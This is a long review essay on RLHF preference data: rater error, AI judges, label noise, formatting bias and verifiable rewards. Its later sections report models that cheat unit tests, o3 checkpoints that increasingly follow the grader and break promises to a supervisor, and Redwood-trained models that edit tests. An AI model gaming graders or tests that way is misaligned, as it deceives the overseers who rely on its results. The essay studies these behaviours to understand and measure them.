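Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted a psychology experiment on "choice blindness". In the original, people chose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph, and most explained a choice they had not made. Wu asked 50 crowd workers to each compare 20 pairs of short chatbot answers from Anthropic's public data. After some choices, a new page showed one answer, labelled as the participant's choice, and asked for a reason. Four times per participant, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

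Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

Wu concludes that raters' preferences depend on how developers elicit them. But participants who failed to notice a swap may still have had a real preference when they first chose. They made that choice with both answers in view, whereas the next page showed a single unlabeled answer and presented it as the one they had chosen. They may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, or trusted the website more than their memory. Many do seem to have remembered something, because in 34.5% of the swaps the reason they gave matched their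 original choice, even though it was no longer on the screen. The reason matched the substituted answer in 21% of the swaps and was too vague to match either in 35.5%. Wu would have had to ask participants to choose again to find out whether their first choices were stable.

Wu also argues that raters who do not object to a swap produce corrupted labels, but in ordinary annotation nobody swaps anything, and the developer stores the rater's first choice. The experiment is better evidence that a common safeguard, asking raters to justify their choices, does not verify those choices, because people can write a plausible justification for either answer. Wu's participants agreed with the original labels on these pairs only 56.1% of the time, which is perhaps more worrying for RLHF.

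### AI judges as a replacement

Wu gave a similar test to fifteen language models that are now well behind the best ones. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When the models had first given only a label, without reasons, four of them accepted the claim much more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, which suggests that it had been relying on its written reasons to notice the false claim.

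Social pressure had a larger effect. Wu correctly told the model which answer it had chosen, but said the other was much better and asked it to reconsider. Across the thirteen models with valid results, the median rate of switching was 91.4%. That matters if a judge discusses its verdict with someone, but developers who use AI judges at scale can record the first verdict.

For AI judges, it matters more whether the first answer matches what people want. AI judges can do well on classification. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers text-labelling tasks from 14 papers, language models agreed with researchers more than crowd workers did. They did worse at predicting what individuals like. In the study of chatbot memory, an AI judge predicted users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time and was more likely than the users to favour answers that used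 their memories. AI judges also agree with each other more than people do, over 90% of the time in the data for *TaP*, but this may partly reflect shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that stronger judges still favour longer answers and are affected by the order of the answers, and that polling a judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated.

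### Contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers

The best recent accounts of commercial rating work come from the news site 404 Media. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes internal documents from a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. For each prompt, the contractors summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. They are instructed to reward accurate help and a natural, suitably warm style. They sometimes also see a summary of what the user has previously asked about, so they know more about the user than InstructGPT's raters did, but they still have to guess what a stranger wanted. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

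Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors had been fired for having a chatbot do their work. Cox cites internal instructions that prohibit reviewers, who check other contractors' work, from using AI or AI-detection software. Reviewers must look for an overall pattern and must not reveal what made them suspicious. One document indicates that OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Mercor, which supplies some of them, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

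The rest comes from anonymous contractors. One said that people use AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. A third, who has worked for various AI companies, reported choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. If true, these accounts show that such practices exist, but not what share of labels they affect.

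### What random errors do

Suppose that each label has a probability ε of being flipped, whatever the prompt and answers. An answer that would have won with probability p then wins with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε) · p

If labels are flipped with probability ε = 15%, a 73% win rate becomes 66%, and the inferred reward gap shrinks from 0.99 to 0.67. As long as ε is below one half, the better answer still wins more often than it loses. With more than two answers, the order that the reward model learns also stays the same if every pair appears equally often, because the flips shrink all the differences between summed win rates by the same factor.

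The flips still compress large gaps the most, as do the random choices that Christiano and colleagues allowed for, so adjusting the KL weight cannot fully undo them. They also make each label less informative. At ε = 15%, a developer needs roughly twice as many comparisons to measure a small gap equally well. A rater who clicks at random flips half of their labels, so if 4% of raters did this, ε would be 2%. The contractor who picks the worst answer adds twice as much to ε per label.

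Wu randomly flipped labels in Anthropic's data to test how much label noise reward models can withstand. For a model with 86 million parameters, flipping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. For one with 2 billion, it took 33%. By the formula, an exact fit would lose at least half of any gap once 25% of labels are flipped, so the larger model lost less of its gap than the formula predicts. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and 4.5 points with 30%.

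Wu presents this as a hidden failure because developers usually monitor accuracy. It is also what one would expect if random flips weaken the signal without changing the order. But the corruption did affect which answers were chosen. Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then judged the chosen answers with the model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of choosing among more answers shrank as corruption increased and vanished at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Even then, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

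The starting level of noise is uncertain. Wu infers from the 63% agreement between researchers and raters in Anthropic's data that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong. If the two groups made independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 24%.

### What systematic errors do

Labeling errors that depend on content can reverse the ranking of two answers. If 15% of all labels are flipped but the flips all fall on a quarter of the prompts, 60% of the labels on those prompts are flipped. On those prompts, an answer that should win 73% of the time wins only 45% of the time.

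Labeling errors reverse close comparisons most easily. To reverse a 73% win rate, errors in one direction must affect more than 23% of the labels, but for a 55% win rate just over 5% is enough. Raters' use of chatbots could cause such a reversal. Suppose people prefer the first of two answers 52% of the time, but a popular chatbot prefers the second 90% of the time. If one label in ten comes from the chatbot, the first answer's win rate drops to 47.8%, and the reward model ranks the second answer higher.

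Wu also tested flipping 30% of the labels, either for the pairs with the smallest reward gaps or for those with the largest. Flipping the smallest-gap pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the largest-gap pairs left it largely intact. This is surprising because flipping the largest-gap pairs would do more harm in a simple reward model with one feature. The result may therefore depend on how these networks learn or on how Wu ranked the pairs.

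Raters' state of mind may also cause systematic error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a share f of the labels comes from stressed raters, and stress raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, its overall win rate rises by f · δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53%, which shifts the reward gap by 0.12. At λ = 0.1, this raises the optimal policy's odds of giving the comforting answer by a factor of 3.3.

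So far this is only a hypothesis. The evidence for stress comes mainly from content moderators, who must view violent and abusive material, rather than from people who rank chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that developers audit their own records by estimating each rater's recent exposure to distressing prompts and time on task, then checking whether preferences drift with them. If preferences stay stable once the audit accounts for topic, model version and changes in the instructions, the hypothesis loses support. Outsiders could test only whether trained models are unusually comforting on distressing topics, and that pattern could have other causes, such as deliberate design.

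Ordinary agreement checks might miss such an effect. *It's Up to Interpretation* used language models as stand-ins for raters in different emotional states. The states changed the preferences, but the usual agreement statistics could not distinguish these changes from random noise. This result may not hold for human raters.

### Methods that allow for wrong labels

If flips are random and the developer knows ε, a modified loss can remove their effect on average:

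corrected loss = ( (1 − ε) · loss(recorded label) − ε · loss(reversed label) ) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied this correction to DPO in 2024. They proved that, for policies that are log-linear in known features and with good data coverage, suboptimality is of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons and ε is the flip rate. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is 1.4 at ε = 15% and 5 at ε = 40%, so at 40% it takes 25 times as much data to match the accuracy of clean labels.

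Bukharin and colleagues, also in 2024, treated wrong labels as rare outliers and fitted a separate correction for each comparison. Their estimate converges to the true reward as the number of comparisons grows, even if the wrong labels are never identified. This guarantee requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the number of comparisons, so it does not cover a constant error rate of 15%.

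No method can fully handle arbitrary errors in a constant fraction of labels. An adversary who can change any 15% of the labels on a pair can make true win rates of 60% and 40% both look like an even split. Any guarantee against such errors must therefore include a loss that more data cannot remove.

Wu objects that robust methods assume developers can identify the pattern of errors and correct for it. Neither Wu nor Ghafouri and colleagues tested that assumption on real labels, since Wu added the flips artificially and Ghafouri and colleagues did not estimate a flip rate. The reactor prompts, where wording moved the average, are evidence against treating all errors as random. Developers can correct some systematic differences when the data show who gave each rating. In *PEBS*, Raj estimated how generously each PRISM rater scored and how much of the scale they used, and adjusting for this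 reduced prediction error by 8.58%.

The slip rate ε is harder to estimate, because a rater who makes a slip and one who is torn between two good answers produce the same label. When one answer is obviously better, raters would almost never choose the other except by mistake, so a developer could measure the slip rate on these easy pairs. But the developer would then have to assume that the rate is the same on close pairs, where a small bias is enough to reverse the ranking.

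## Whether preferred answers are good answers

If raters never made mistakes and never disagreed, a theorem could guarantee a policy with a high true reward, but whether the policy's answers were good would still depend on what the raters' choices represented. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play. Developers seldom say which role they intend, although it affects who should rate, how to combine the ratings and what counts as a mistake.

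### Whose standard a rater applies

Coyne describes three roles that raters can have. They can extend the designers' judgement to answers the designers have no time to read. They can provide evidence about something outside themselves, either a fact or what a community thinks. Or they can have authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects. The table applies this account to four of Coyne's examples.

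| Question | Role | Who should rate | How to pool | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Majority, with dissent as noise | A departure from the designers' view |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Majority | A false judgement |
| Is it offensive to repeat a swear word from a song? | Evidence about a community | A representative sample | Share who say yes | A sample that misstates the community's view |
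| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | Authority | A random, representative panel | A fair procedure, such as a vote | An unfair panel or procedure |

Suppose raters split 70 to 30 on each question. On tone, the designers could overrule all of them. On the dose, a majority vote helps find the correct answer only if raters tend to be right. On the swear word, the developer wants to know how many people would take offence, so the 30% are part of the answer. On the election, the 30% were outvoted, but they didn't make an error.

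Coyne reads InstructGPT as extension, because its developers screened raters for agreement with the researchers. Anthropic's 2022 project fits the evidence role better, because Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement. The authority role is rarer. Coyne's example is "jury learning", in which a developer decides which groups' judgements should count and in what proportion. An ordinary pool of crowd workers has little claim to authority, because nobody chose it to represent the public.

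Problems arise when a project mixes the roles. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but that instruction alone did not specify whose standard to apply. One rater might apply company policy, another a personal view and a third the view of most people. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters agree so little. It would also violate the assumption of a single true reward, even among raters who want the same things from a chatbot.

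Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements of each quality from raters suited to judge it. The developer must then weigh accuracy against tone to train one policy. Coyne accepts that this leaves open whose judgement should set the weights.

### Preferences as the goal or as data

A more basic objection is that even a person's real preferences are the wrong target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that those preferences change with time, circumstances and the people they are with. A system that aims to satisfy someone's current preferences may manipulate them. People may also prefer something for themselves that they would reject on reflection. In one example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but this does not settle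 whether developers should provide one.

Some options may also be impossible to rank. Someone torn between two careers may remain torn after one offers slightly better pay. No single set of rewards can represent this pattern, which also appeared in the near-duplicate answers discussed earlier.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an assistant with standards for good assistance that the affected people could agree on. They think a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user and refuses to harm others. Preferences would then be data about how well an answer meets those standards.

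Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the usual description of RLHF more than its practice. They point out that raters already judge things such as how well a response follows instructions, which is different from saying what they would enjoy. They also accept that scoring responses with a single number can work in a narrow context, such as travel planning or maths homework, where people readily trade one value against another. They doubt that it works for an assistant that helps someone with many parts of life over a long period.

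The theorems still hold if the true reward measures how well an answer meets a standard instead of how much someone wants it, because their proofs don't depend on which of these it measures. However, the raters' choices must then be noisy measurements of that standard. Whether they are is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between accuracy, tone and safety.

The best defence of preferences is practical. A comparison can reflect many qualities at once without anyone having to list them, and people's votes track capability to some extent. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask their own questions and compare answers from two unnamed models. The resulting model ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and at 0.75 with a test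 of expert-level science, neither of which used the visitors' votes.

This supports using votes to rank models, but RLHF usually requires a harder comparison, between answers from the same policy or similar ones. These answers differ much less in accuracy than those of 116 models of very different ability. Votes could identify the more capable models and still often favour the worse of two answers from one model.

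### Confidence and factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared crowd workers' overall quality scores for 900 outputs with a second group's labels for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevance and false statements. Six of the ten helped to predict the overall score, and the others were too rare to matter much. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

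In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models sound either authoritative or uncertain. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error and used their labels as an estimate of the truth. Crowd workers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive answers. They also thought the uncertain answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The uncertain answers were often shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

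Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. This alone does not prove that raters were biased, since better answers may deserve more confidence, but the errors they missed are harder to explain that way. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality score. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too. All of these models are now far behind the best ones.

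More recent work suggests that factual errors can still escape users. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked a sample of 50 of people's conversations with models. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it offers evidence both for and against using preferences to judge quality. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, where preferences are a more natural measure, but plausible mistakes were common in the factual answers.

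### Length and formatting

Zilinskas and colleagues measured how an answer's presentation changed its odds of winning a vote, after controlling for which model wrote it. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. The increase fell to 11% when they also controlled for length and language, which is enough to turn an even chance of winning into 52.6%. More varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%, and greater length raised them by 8%.

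Optimisation can amplify small effects like these. If a reward model learned the 11% figure as the value of bold text, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of choosing the bolder of two otherwise equal answers by 1.11^(1/λ), which is 2.8 at λ = 0.1.

The votes alone do not show whether the preference for bold text is a bias. Bold text may help readers find what they need, or better answers may happen to use more of it. The association was much weaker in longer conversations, at 3%, than after a single exchange, at 16%. People may rely less on formatting as they read more, but they also choose when to continue a conversation, so the longer conversations may differ in other ways.

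Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether removing the influence of formatting from a ranking of models makes it agree better with capability tests, as it should if formatting is merely a distraction. They used seven benchmarks, four of which appear in the table.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Also adjusted for length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
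| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven, though none of the changes was statistically clear. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but there was no sign in the benchmark results that the new order was better. *compar:IA* (2026), written by the website's makers, similarly warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully, and that bias towards a style is hard to separate from a real preference for it. It does not consider the votes invalid for these reasons.

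*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to label the traits of answers in 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a larger voting site, and measured how strongly votes favoured each trait on a scale from −1 to 1. If a trait distinguished the answers in every pair, a strength of 0.10 would mean that the answer with more of it won 55% of the time. Structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confidence 0.10, while admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05. Voters therefore favoured correctness, at least as an AI judge perceived it, but they also favoured formatting, verbosity and confidence, which can hide errors.

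Developers can tailor a model to such tastes. Around the time Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, Chatbot Arena was testing an experimental version of the model. Findeis and colleagues compared answers from the two versions and found that, in nearly every pair, the arena version's answer was more verbose and enthusiastic and used more bold text. The arena version's leaderboard rank was a poor guide to the model that people could download.

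Tastes may also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies rising standards among Chatbot Arena's visitors, using months of blind votes on fixed model versions. If higher standards lowered every answer's reward by the same amount, comparisons would stay the same, though more visitors would vote that both answers were bad. But if people tired of one style, a model trained on old comparisons would be fitted to tastes that users no longer had.

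Correcting for length during training is difficult because longer answers are sometimes better. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers were only slightly longer on average, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies such slight skews. Two methods for removing the influence of length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct school maths answers of varying length. One model rewarded verbosity, while more advanced ones could overcorrect and penalise it.

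### When raters no longer supply the reward

Developers can also get the reward from an AI judge, written principles that such a judge applies, a rubric (a list of criteria, each worth some points), or a program that checks the answer. Each source removes some assumptions of RLHF theory and adds others.

| Source of reward | No longer needed | Still needed | New assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | People choose by a known formula | The judge wants what users want | Training does not find answers that fool the judge |
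| Written principles | Raters share one unstated standard | Somebody weighs conflicting principles | The judge reads the words as their authors meant them |
| Rubric | Choices reveal how much better one answer is | The points reflect what matters | The list leaves out nothing important |
| Automatic check | A learned reward model | Passing the check means success | The policy cannot cheat the check |

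An AI judge can compare as many answers as the developer can afford, including the policy's newest ones, which eases the shortage of comparisons and improves coverage. However, any resulting guarantee concerns the judge's preferences, and the judge's mistakes may not average out. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven AI judges with human voters on Chatbot Arena. All seven differed from the voters in the same direction on length, creativity and bold text, so polling several of them would have preserved much of the error. GPT-4.1 differed least on all three.

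AI judges can also exaggerate human tastes. In data that Findeis and colleagues examined, the preference for verbose answers measured 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among other people and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and AI judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%. It also reports a similar imbalance in the human choices used to train popular reward models. Replacing human raters with a model can preserve their biases, because the model may have learned from people like them.

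In Constitutional AI, developers write principles and a language model judges which answers follow them better. People can therefore inspect the standard and argue about it before training. In Coyne's terms, writing the principles extends the designers' judgement, while the model supplies evidence from its pretraining text about what the words mean. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant, a representative group writes the principles, which gives the principles a better claim to authority. The problem of pooling remains in both versions. If one principle favours a frank answer and another a kind one, somebody still has to decide how much each should count.

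Coyne cites early studies in which training on AI feedback matched or beat RLHF on benchmarks. These results are encouraging about cost and performance, but they do not show that the AI judge interprets "harmful" in a principle as its writers intended.

A rubric makes the trade-offs between qualities of an answer explicit. If correctness earns 4 points and each of five presentation criteria earns 1, a polished wrong answer beats a plain correct one by 5 to 4. A developer can see that flaw and change the points, which is harder with a reward model. But a missing criterion is harder to notice than a badly weighted one. A rubric for medical advice that omitted drug interactions would give full marks to an otherwise good answer that ignored them.

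Asking raters to score criteria separately does not guarantee that they judge each one independently. As a check, Hosking and colleagues placed a response to a different request alongside some outputs. Raters correctly marked the misplaced response as irrelevant, but they also rated it less factual, although its truth did not depend on the request. A poor first impression apparently affected their ratings on other criteria. Assertiveness had a similar effect on factual judgements, since those raters missed errors even though they were asked about facts separately.

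When a program can test an answer, the developer doesn't need a reward model or a theory of how people choose. Coverage matters in a different way, because training has nothing to reinforce unless the policy sometimes produces a passing answer. The remaining danger is that an answer can pass the test without solving the problem.

Suppose that on a hard coding task the reference model solves the problem honestly once in 10,000 attempts and cheats the tests once in 1,000. Passing the tests earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. With a KL penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of passing by about 22,000. It then cheats 87% of the time and solves the problem honestly 9% of the time. Cheating remains ten times as common as honest solutions, as in the reference model, because both earn the same reward and the KL penalty preserves their ratio.

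### Whether a model learns the task or the grader

In a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues examined what such training teaches a model to pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

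Such conflicts seldom appear so openly. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that cares about the task and one that cares about the grader behave identically. The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, an automatic grader rewarded one way of writing code while users preferred another. The other set swapped these preferences.
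2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described preferences but never showed a model acting on them.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how often each used the style in question.

The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

Giving the two parties opposite preferences matters because, if the documents had mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might have assumed that users wanted the same thing. The researchers repeated the procedure for three harmless coding styles, and the preference opposing the grader's came from users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

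Across 14 coding evaluations of four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model, the tendency to side with the grader grew as training continued. The checkpoints came from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model's behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to complete the task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

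| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The striking change was therefore the drop to 9%, which happened even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

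Højmark and colleagues checked the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to edit the unit tests (small programs that check the code). On one coding style, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points for one model, compared with 33 for its original version, and 15 points for the other model, compared with 2 for its original version. Results were more mixed for models trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party on short Python tasks, but on the other three evaluations the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

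The evidence for growth comes from one training run, mostly short coding tasks and checkpoints that had received no safety training. It does not show how the released o3 behaved, or whether training on human comparisons has the same effect. Other evidence suggests that o3 is not the only model aware of being graded. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports internal signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it.

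A bound on suboptimality cannot distinguish between two policies that give the same answers in training, because they earn the same reward. The policies could still act differently when given inputs suggesting that the grader has changed or is gone.

### What human comparisons still govern in 2026

In the 2026 disclosures described in the first section, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not say which qualities human comparisons control. The published recipes for Mellum2 and Rufus-Air suggest that automatic checks have replaced preferences in much of mathematics and coding, and that preferences matter most for tone, style and usefulness in conversation.

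A revised version of *Feedback Forensics* cites an April 2026 account from OpenAI that its models had begun to mention goblins excessively after flawed personality training. Findeis and colleagues argue that conventional benchmarks struggle to catch such changes in tone, because nobody can define the right personality in advance.

Developers may want to know how a model produced an output even when it looks correct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds preliminary comparisons between this method and monitoring a model's written reasoning. A confession can give raters information missing from the answer, but it helps only if it is truthful.

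Much practical advice makes factual claims that no simple program can test, and raters may not notice when it is wrong. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) studied advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Participants rated how confident they felt about following each answer and how difficult it would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and answers in which experts found faults.
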